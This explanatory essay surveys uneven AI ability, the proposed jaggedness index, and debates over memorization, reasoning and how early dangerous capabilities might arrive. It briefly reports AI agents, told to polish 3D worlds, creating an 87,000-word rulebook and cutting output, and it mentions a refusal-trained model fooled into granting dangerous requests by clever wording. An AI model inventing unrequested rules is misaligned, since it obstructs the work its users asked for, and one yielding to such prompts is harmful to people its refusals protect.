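# Uneven AI abilities: what they show about memorization and about when danger arrives

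## What uneven AI ability is and what people infer from it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that looks odd by human standards. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with Claude to find it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The work took months, with expert guidance throughout, according to press coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean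 and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

That same week, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made of questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong. The five best models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires correct answers every time across a question and its close variants. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly at least once in four tries, so the exam is better evidence that such failures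 exist than of how often an ordinary user meets one.

Uneven AI ability is usually called jaggedness. Researchers describe it using a capability profile, which is a system's measured performance on each of a chosen set of tasks. Jaggedness is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across those tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. The comparison with people matters because people are uneven too. Under the definition in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a model with the same peaks and dips as a typical human population is smooth, even if it beats people at everything. An ability far above the rest of the profile is a spike, and one far below it is a valley. The floor is the level the system reaches on every task in the set.

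The word "jagged" goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that first appeared in September 2023. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem about as hard but that it cannot do. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence", with the example of a model that could not work out whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to *Phrase*, O'Toole's 2026 note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, which he had co-written, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term there. The observation is much older. In 1988 Hans Moravec remarked that machines could outdo people at some demanding tasks while struggling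 with seemingly basic ones such as perception.

### How a language model is made

Much of the argument about uneven AI ability depends on whether models "memorize" or "generalize", and those words mean little without some idea of how developers build a model.

A language model is a network of simulated neurons whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network a stretch of text with the next word missing, and the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) in The Yale Review gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Words such as "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then compares the output with the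 word that came next in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The developer repeats this step across web pages, books, transcripts and other available text.

The procedure rewards good prediction but leaves open how the network achieves it. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) illustrates the possibilities with a small language model trained on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols in the sentence record the starting position, each later symbol records which tile moves, and a full stop marks the end. After the starting position, predicting the next symbol therefore means choosing the next move.

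Suppose such a model solves a puzzle. It may have memorized the solution, meaning that this exact puzzle was in the training data and the model reproduces the recorded moves. It may have retrieved the answer in a looser sense, by recalling solutions to similar positions and blending them. Or it may have generalized, meaning that its weights encode a method that works on positions unlike any in the data. The 15 puzzle has about ten trillion solvable starting positions, so a practical training set can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and memorization alone can't solve the rest. It is much harder to tell whether a model is blending solutions or using a method, and much of the dispute is about this question.

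A model trained only to predict text is not yet a usable assistant. Developers next pay people to compare several answers to the same request and pick the best, and they train the model towards the preferred ones. A further stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. The developer sets problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to imitate.

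This training works only where results are easy to check. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that mathematics and code supply a clear signal of success, whereas business strategy, event planning and scheduling a child's summer camps do not. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that such training makes models more jagged, because it improves them at particular tasks. It also makes the term "memorizing" harder to apply, because a model that has practised on its own attempts is not copying human text, yet what it has learned might still serve only for the kinds of problems it practised on.

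### The argument that the danger is far off

One inference from jaggedness is reassuring. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Language models fail at tasks where a system that could reason in general would succeed.
2. The best explanation of these failures is that the models retrieve and blend material close to their training data.
3. A system that works by retrieval cannot handle situations that are really new.
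4. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it could handle such situations.
5. So catastrophic danger from AI is not near.

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the fullest statement of this line of thought. Many people on that discussion site work on or worry about the risks of AI. Under Yarrow Bouchard's demanding definition, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) must at least match people in how few examples it needs to learn from, in reliability, in adapting to new problems with no training examples, and in producing original ideas. Bouchard links this to danger in one sentence, writing that only such a system could plausibly automate all human labour "or cunningly take over the world". Bouchard puts the chance of one by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, and is more than 95% confident in that figure.

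Bouchard supports the first two premises partly with puzzles. Researchers at Apple tested "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi, a game of moving discs between pegs. Giving the models the algorithm for solving it did not improve their results, and Bouchard asks whether that can be real intelligence. He also cites a talk by the AI researcher François Chollet, who says companies repair such failures by paying large workforces to write new training examples for each gap. On this view, a new version of a model can improve without getting any better at problems the new examples don't cover.

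Bouchard also gives little weight to high scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. Benchmark designers need questions that software can grade, which excludes most intellectual work, and a model's training data may have included the answers or similar ones. Bouchard points out that if scoring above 100 on an IQ test made a system an AGI, AGI would have arrived several years ago.

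Bouchard thinks paid work is the better test. If models did the same intellectual tasks as people, they ought to be replacing workers or making them more productive, and in October 2025 Bouchard saw little of either. Bouchard cites a study of customer support staff that found mixed results, including a negative effect on the most experienced, and a study by the evaluation group METR in which programmers were 19% less productive with an AI assistant. Attempts to use models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, looked even worse. Bouchard concludes that, judging by economic usefulness, it is closer to the truth to say that models can do almost nothing than that they can do basically anything. Bouchard also writes that no one had yet gotten a language model to make a novel scientific discovery, and Alpöge released his proof thirteen months later.

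Even if all four premises are true, they describe the models of the time, and the conclusion is about the future. Bouchard therefore adds two claims. The first is that making language models larger will not fix their flaws, because the gains are shrinking and the supply of text is running out. The second is that some other approach will eventually do better, but is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

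Steven Byrnes, who does research on making advanced AI safe, disputed the second claim in the comments. He agrees with much of the rest, and does not expect language models to become AGI either. But he pointed out that the approach behind them was little more than a paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later the models were passing graduate examinations in every field. He would start from roughly even odds that a new approach needs no more than seven years. Bouchard replied that the low figure rests on intuition from watching the field, and added that Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher with a rival approach, expects that approach to need at least a decade. Bouchard also treats how early to prepare for AGI as a separate question, which the post does not try to settle.

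In her essay, Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has worked on AI for decades, gives a more careful version of the worry about what models really learn. She acknowledges their successes, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but is troubled that skill at one thing usually predicts skill at similar things in people but not in models. A model may answer a question perfectly and then stumble when someone rewords it, or summarize a real book well and a nonexistent one just as confidently. She writes that this arguably comes from the limits of learning from language alone, whereas people seek out information, act on the world and care about the results. If a model has an internal picture of the world, it is not like ours.

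Much of her argument is about measurement. Exams written for people assume that the test taker has not memorized large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in the data. A network that classified skin lesions accurately relied on whether the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often did.

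This supports the first premise of the reassuring argument and, to some extent, the second. Mitchell stops there, without claiming that models only retrieve or inferring that danger is remote. One of her examples of unevenness is a system that was extensively trained to refuse dangerous requests but can still be fooled into granting them by a cleverly worded prompt.

### The argument that some dangers come early

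Others look at the same uneven profile and become more worried. Their argument has a different middle:

1. Language models have strengths and weaknesses that differ markedly from the human pattern.
2. This will remain so for some time while their abilities grow.
3. Some large-scale harms require great ability in only one or a few dangerous areas.
4. So some dangerous abilities will arrive long before general competence.
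5. They may also arrive with little notice.

Toner makes the case for the second premise. She points out that some work is easier to check than other work, and that some context is easier to give a model. A programmer can hand a model an entire code base as text, but no one can do the same with what a university grants manager knows, because it is spread across awkward web portals, outdated guidance and people who know whom to ask. In some settings adversaries try to make the system fail, and some jobs require physical work. Toner expects progress on many of these fronts, at different speeds, so she wants more attention to the order in which abilities arrive. She adds that continued jaggedness is no reason to expect a quiet future.

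Some people doubt that AI abilities will stay uneven, because they expect AI systems that can do AI research to use that ability to fix their own weaknesses. Toner allows that they could be right. Morris and colleagues believe that unevenness is likely to last but mention the same possibility, and the forum post *Intelligence Is Jagged* predicts visibly uneven progress only until AI can improve itself in some such way.

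The plainest source for the third premise is Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*. It argues that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model with strong biological abilities, even if the model is bad at unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday. The same reasoning applies to large-scale cyberattacks and to helping an amateur build a dirty bomb. The article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It concedes that some risks, such as humans losing control of an AI system, do depend on general intelligence.

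One of two reasons a dangerous ability could arrive with little notice is that people may be watching the wrong thing. Morris and colleagues reason that people could extrapolate from the general level of ability if all abilities rose evenly, but when abilities are uneven, anyone who tracks only the weakest ones can miss a sharp rise in another. Their example is a sudden gain in finding software vulnerabilities, which could expose power grids or banks before defences are ready.

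The other support concerns thresholds. Some critics of takeover scenarios, the philosopher William MacAskill among them, argue that progress has been gradual and that dangerous abilities are therefore unlikely to appear suddenly. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that this confuses an underlying quantity with the abilities people care about. The first can rise smoothly while the second jump. Some arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a harmful project has fifty steps and that every one must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the project about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it completes one in thirteen, and at 99% about three in five. (The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that the model never repairs a mistake, so real projects will behave less neatly.)

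### Where the two arguments part

Both arguments begin from the observation that models' strengths and weaknesses are not the ones we would expect from a human. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) suggests that people draw different conclusions from this partly because some prefer to judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst. Coey finds that this preference seems to track people's overall view of what AI can do closely, though in principle optimists and pessimists could use either standard. Bouchard treats the weaknesses as evidence about what kind of system a language model is. Transformer holds that how capable a model is in its strongest areas matters in itself, regardless of its abilities elsewhere.

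The second argument has no premise about how models work, so settling whether they only retrieve would not settle how dangerous they are. Transformer allows that a model may seem far from intelligent and still hold and organize knowledge in ways that could be extremely dangerous. Someone could accept that models only retrieve and blend, and still fear what a malicious chemist might do with a very good retrieval system. The second argument conflicts directly with the fourth premise of the reassuring argument, that catastrophe requires a system able to handle really new problems.

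The two arguments lead to different practical advice. If the first is sound, governments and funders can treat catastrophic AI risk as distant and take a model's blunders as a reason for calm. If the second is sound, those blunders don't show that the danger is far off. Morris and colleagues would have society track which spikes in ability are growing fastest and strengthen the exposed sectors in advance. Toner wants a hard push now on AI for defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, so that those abilities don't lag.

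## Measuring unevenness, and its shape in 2026

People who call a model jagged usually point to a pair of examples, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a misread clock. Two examples can show that a model's abilities are uneven, but not how uneven they are or whether the next model is more even than the last. In January 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed a measure of this unevenness, the jaggedness index.

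### How the index works

The first step is to choose the tasks, and Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list. One divides thinking into ten to twenty broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, as psychologists do when they study human intelligence. Another covers practical skills such as writing and coding, but it can become unmanageable. One European catalogue of work skills has about 14,000 entries. The last covers what people use AI for, which matters to policymakers but lags behind what models can do.

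The next step is to find out how well people do the same tasks. The comparison group can be a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The model's result on each task then becomes a distance from the human average, in units of the human standard deviation. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) For task *i*, the formula is:

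z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's result, μᵢ the human average and σᵢ the human standard deviation. The "max" and "min" clip extreme values, so with C set at 3, a model ten standard deviations above the human average gets 3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman result could outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score.

The index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

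J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J measures only how far a model's scores spread, so a model that beats the average person by the same margin at everything gets a J of 0, as does one that is equally bad at everything.

The paper's worked example uses two tests. The AIME is a 15-question American mathematics competition for school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid.

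| | AIME 2025 result | AIME z-score | ARC-AGI-1 result | ARC z-score | Average z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differ by about 3, so its J is 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's differ by 1.82, so its J is 0.91. On this measure Google's newer model is better and more even, mainly because it caught up on the visual puzzles.

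### What the index misses

Morris and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and leave serious measurement to others. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model. But the example does show how the index behaves, including some awkward properties.

Part of the fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 comes from the maximum score on the mathematics test. Full marks on the AIME correspond to a z-score of +2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, at +1.99, could gain only another half a standard deviation. On the puzzles it could gain more than two and a half. A successor that improved greatly at both would almost inevitably look smoother. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, which counts as somewhat jagged, because a perfect score on the puzzles is only 1.57 standard deviations above the human average.

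The two human averages also come from different populations. Students must do well in an earlier competition to sit the AIME, and the paper treats them as experts, while the puzzle average comes from ordinary adults. Most adults would solve few or no AIME problems, so compared with them, both models would probably reach the +3 ceiling in mathematics. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, even though neither model had changed.

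For tracking dangerous abilities, the most important flaw in J is that it clips scores at three standard deviations. If a model matches the average person on four tasks and is three standard deviations better on a fifth, breaking into computers, its J is 1.2. If it improves to ten standard deviations better on that task, J stays at 1.2, though without clipping it would be 4. A model that is average on four tasks and three standard deviations worse than people at reading clocks also gets 1.2, so J cannot distinguish a dangerous strength from a harmless weakness. The paper mentions a median-based method as an alternative to clipping, but if that method replaced the standard deviation across tasks, all three models would score zero. Morris and colleagues hope that large changes in J could give early notice of safety problems. The full list of scores would be a better guide for that purpose,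 ideally with experts as the comparison group and a high limit on scores or none.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Replacing the single mathematics test in the worked example with four on which Gemini 2.5 Pro does equally well, while keeping the one puzzle test, lowers its J from 1.50 to 1.20. A single spike of +3 among a hundred otherwise average tasks gives a J of only 0.30. J has no single correct value because there is no neutral list of everything a mind can do.

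Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, expresses the best result on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline. This method doesn't require knowing how much people vary. But the best results on different benchmarks may come from different models, so the chart shows what the field as a whole can do, not how one system's abilities vary.

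Researchers can also measure unevenness by comparing models with each other instead of with people. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability and calculates separate versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167. These differences show unevenness only relative to other models, and two models could have identical profiles that were both very unlike a human's.

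### Jagged compared with whom?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept, so one could object that it is not really a fact about the model. If language models were the baseline, people would be the jagged ones, far worse at recalling obscure facts and far better at tying shoelaces.

Hans Moravec's 1988 observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, supports the objection. He found that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception, the reverse of what most people would guess. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at them, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. On this account, how hard a task feels to us reflects our evolutionary history and is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. The pattern persists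 in robotics. According to Stanford HAI, robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks on a benchmark of simulated object handling but at only 12% of real household tasks.

Individual people are uneven too. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with the average of many people, which has a J of 0 by construction, but no individual matches that average. If ability at competition mathematics and ability at visual puzzles each followed a bell curve and were unrelated, about 20% of people would have a J at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about 3% would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If the correlation were 0.5, the figures would fall to about 7% and 0.3%. So on these two tests, the older model's unevenness would be very rare in a person, while the newer model's would only be unusual. The index would be more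 informative if its users also reported how uneven individual people are on the same tasks.

It is strange to expect a non-human mind to have uniform abilities, because it would have to find tasks hard in the same proportions as we do, even if it had read millions of books and never held a cup. If it did, that would not prove that it thought like a person, since it could reach the same scores by other means.

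This matters for the reassuring argument, whose first premise is that models fail where a general reasoner would succeed. A task that is easy for people may not be easy for every general reasoner, because people may rely on good eyesight or a lifetime of handling objects. A high J alone therefore doesn't support the premise. It does indicate how badly our usual ways of judging ability will mislead us. We trust an accountant who can handle a difficult tax case to add up a column of figures, but the same inference is unsafe with a jagged system.

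### Clocks, and how failures become famous

The AI failures that people know about are a biased sample. People share surprising blunders, but rarely share failures at tasks experts also find hard or routine successes such as spelling a word correctly. Benchmark designers also look for blunders. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes reading analogue clocks as trivial for humans and a struggle for current models, which makes it a good test. Companies, on the other hand, announce their most impressive successes. A profile assembled from well-known examples therefore includes both extremes but little of the middle, so it will look more jagged than one based on a fair sample of tasks.

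Models still read clocks far less accurately than people do. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces, and tested eleven models from six companies and five people, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The people got 89.1% right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13.3%, according to The Decoder. By March 2026, Stanford HAI reports, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High at 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three.

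The models' scores also vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 comes last in Stanford HAI's chart of fifteen models, with 8.9%, though the same report places it at the top of the Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version but 14.4% in the version that reasons at length before answering.

Illingworth puts the best score in September 2026 at 66.7%, five times the figure of a year earlier. A little of this rise may come from changes in the test or in how people run it, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 13.3% at launch to 18.9% in Stanford HAI's chart. Most of the improvement must be real, though, and it shows that a well-known weakness can shrink quickly without disappearing.

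It is harder to say why it is filling. Once a failure is famous, developers have a reason to train on it directly. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading familiar styles of clock, but not real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When the models confused the hour and minute hands, they also got worse at judging which way the hands pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty has less to do with missing data than with combining several visual cues in one image. If so, a company could raise its score on one set of clocks without much reducing the underlying weakness.

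### A car park and a business plan

*DrivingBench*, from September 2026, tests a more demanding mixture of seeing and acting. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a fixed course of traffic cones, with a human supervisor ready to brake. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) describes the setup in *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026). The model receives camera images and the car's speed and steering position. It can look around, set a direction and speed, or stop. An existing driver-assistance program, openpilot, turns its commands into steering, acceleration and braking. The course has a left turn, a straight, a gentle bend and a right turn.

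Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way round on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 9%, 10% and then 45%. Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's AI company, never got past 11%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, stopped at 6% all three times.

It is remarkable that a model not built for driving can take a car round a course at all. Astra took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to cover 134.7 metres, an average of about 1.5 kilometres per hour, which is well below walking pace. 钛媒体 points out that the course was in an empty car park and the test followed no country's licensing standard. With so few attempts, the exact percentages mean little. The models also ran inside different companies' software, which may account for some of the differences. But Astra and Sol both ran in OpenAI's Codex,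 and Astra finished the course while Sol barely left the start, even though they are only four points apart on Epoch's scale of general ability, at 166 and 162.

AI's weaknesses in work done entirely at a computer have become harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and published his impressions in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) when the model was released in November. He judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He writes that the remaining unevenness is no longer about simple errors or made-up facts.

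Mollick asked the model, for instance, to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six working games on the first try. He also told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that uses public agendas from 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before they go out to tender. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, which it estimated had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

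The gaps appeared when Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form people would enjoy. He checked the result and found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model gave confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said. It caught none of these problems itself, but fixed each within minutes once he pointed it out. He is unsure whether to blame the model's taste, his own instructions or a mere difference of opinion.

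A larger project went wrong in a different way, because the model could carry out a complicated task to the end but couldn't judge when to stop. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news site, reports that Mollick had the model direct a group of AI agents in building 3D worlds, and they made 328 in two days. He then told them to stop starting new worlds and polish the ones they had. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten, and he found that the agents had created a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

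This is one enthusiastic user's account, based on tasks he chose and mostly judged himself. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) thinks it reasonable to trust Mollick's honesty and finds the demonstration convincing, but adds that he could not afford to test the model on the same things. Simple errors still occur, as the coffee mugs show, though the best models now make them rarely enough that Mollick could work for days without finding them worth mentioning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a less flattering trial, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

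Mollick's examples also raise a difficulty for any index, because weaknesses that are hard to grade are easy to leave off the list of tasks. An AIME answer is right or wrong, and researchers can look up how well people do, but there is no human average for noticing that a website is dull or that a rulebook has grown too long. A model could get a low J on tasks that are easy to grade and still be much weaker in taste and judgement.

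## What retrieval, separate skills and general reasoning each predict

Even a perfect measure of a model's unevenness would not show what causes it. A model that wins mathematics medals but misreads clocks may have memorized a great deal of mathematics. It may have really learned mathematics but not how to read clocks. Or it may reason well in general but perceive images poorly.

These possibilities correspond to three accounts of why language models succeed. On the retrieval account, a model recalls and blends material close to its training data. On the separate-skills account, it has many real skills, but developers had to train for each one, and each carries over only a little to other kinds of problem. On the general-reasoning account, most of its success comes from one broad problem-solving ability that carries over to new problems.

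The 15 puzzle helps to tell the three explanations apart. A model that only retrieves should do badly on positions unlike those in its training data. One that has learned the puzzle as a separate skill should solve almost any position, but that skill should help it very little with a Rubik's cube. A general reasoner should make some progress even on a newly invented puzzle explained to it in a paragraph.

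A single model could use retrieval, separate skills and general reasoning on different tasks, so the dispute is about which explains most of what models achieve. None of the three accounts requires a model to be equally good at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others, and a general reasoner that had learned mostly from text might show the same pattern.

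### How much counts as retrieval?

People use "retrieval" to mean at least three things. A school problem might ask for the slope of the line through the points (2, 3) and (6, 11). The answer is 2, because the line rises by 8 over a horizontal distance of 4.

The most literal kind of retrieval is recalling an answer, where the training data contained this question with these numbers and the model reproduces the "2" that followed.

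Filling in a remembered template goes a step further. The model's training data included many worked solutions that subtract one height from the other and divide by the horizontal distance, and the model repeats the pattern with new numbers. This goes wrong when a problem only appears to fit the template, such as when one point lies directly above the other and the division has no answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, criticizes this kind of failure in *AGI versus "broad, shallow intelligence"*. He wants a system to solve a puzzle by reasoning about the things in it, and complains that models work by "superficial analogy to the words in similar problems".

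The loosest kind is recombining remembered procedures. A model asked whether the point (9, 17) lies on the same line can calculate a second slope, compare it with the first and conclude that the point does, even if no document contains those steps in that order. But a pupil who had learned about slopes would do the same, and we would call it reasoning. Much of a typical mathematical proof also consists of known techniques arranged in a new way.

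A retrieval account that includes recombination therefore rules out very little. To refute it, someone would have to find a success that did not draw on any procedure in the training data, and few human achievements would pass that test.

This is a serious problem for the reassuring argument, because it is hard to find one meaning of "retrieval" that makes both its second and third premises plausible. The second premise, that models retrieve and blend, is most plausible if blending includes recombining procedures. The third, that a system which works by retrieval cannot handle really new situations, is plausible only if retrieval means recalling answers and filling in templates.

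### Chollet: from memorization to knowledge coverage

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, stated the retrieval account in February 2024, when he wrote that language models are "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and "work via memorization and interpolation". Willison (2024), a programmer, quoted the remark on his blog. Interpolating means estimating values between known points, such as a child's height at seven from measurements at six and eight. Chollet thought memorization and interpolation were useful for known tasks but not for adapting to new ones.

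His account always included retrieving procedures as well as answers. In October 2023 he had compared a model to a database of millions of small programs that blend into one another, with the prompt as the search query. Retrieving a procedure is already close to the loosest grade of retrieval.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the benchmark's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year. In remarks Willison collected, Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before" in OpenAI's GPT models. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning until it finds one that solves the task. A few weeks later he wrote that a system that passes the test has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and is more than "pure memorized skill".

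By January 2026 Chollet was close to the separate-skills account. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the necessary knowledge and something can check the results. It says human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way, and suggests that AI's dependence on knowledge is what people mean by jagged intelligence. Extending a model to a new field therefore costs money, because someone has to collect the knowledge and build the checks.

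In March, ARC Prize (2026), the organization Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how far models can get without such preparation. It consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out how each game behaves and what counts as winning. People scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and so did poorly in games unlike any they had played.

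In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system that failed at every unfamiliar game could not have scored that high. But the benchmark had been public for five months, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. The score is strong evidence against simple retrieval but much weaker evidence for one general ability.

### Kambhampati and the renamed blocks

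Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, held a view much like Chollet's and could test it with planning problems, in which the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another. In Blocks World, the classic example, the actions are picking up and stacking blocks.

Kambhampati (2024) argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that models perform "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored text exactly, whereas a model generates a likely continuation word by word, mixing its sources. GPT-4 solved about 30% of his group's Blocks World problems. When the group renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, GPT-4's success rate fell sharply, while ordinary planning software had no trouble.

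Later models did better. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) gives results for 600 problems in each version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8% with the ordinary names and none with the changed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% and 52.8%, respectively. The group's first paper on o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), discusses the model under the heading "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning".

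Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and have since run it on newer models. They wrote 45 new problems in each of eight areas, including some with hundreds of blocks, and made a disguised version by replacing every name with a random string. DeepSeek-R1 solved 40.8% fewer problems when they were disguised, GPT-5 25.9% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 5.7% fewer. Gemini still solved 231 of the 360 disguised problems, three fewer than the best conventional planning program.

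In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight disguised areas from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. It never identified the other four. If its success depended on recognizing the areas, its total should have fallen much less in the four it identified. But the total fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the identified areas and from 141 to 134 in the others.

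Kambhampati and colleagues still explain such progress in terms of retrieval. They describe training on automatically checked answers as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". In 2025 they considered it unsettled whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. In a July interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati placed the models between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a model "is reasoning like a human would".

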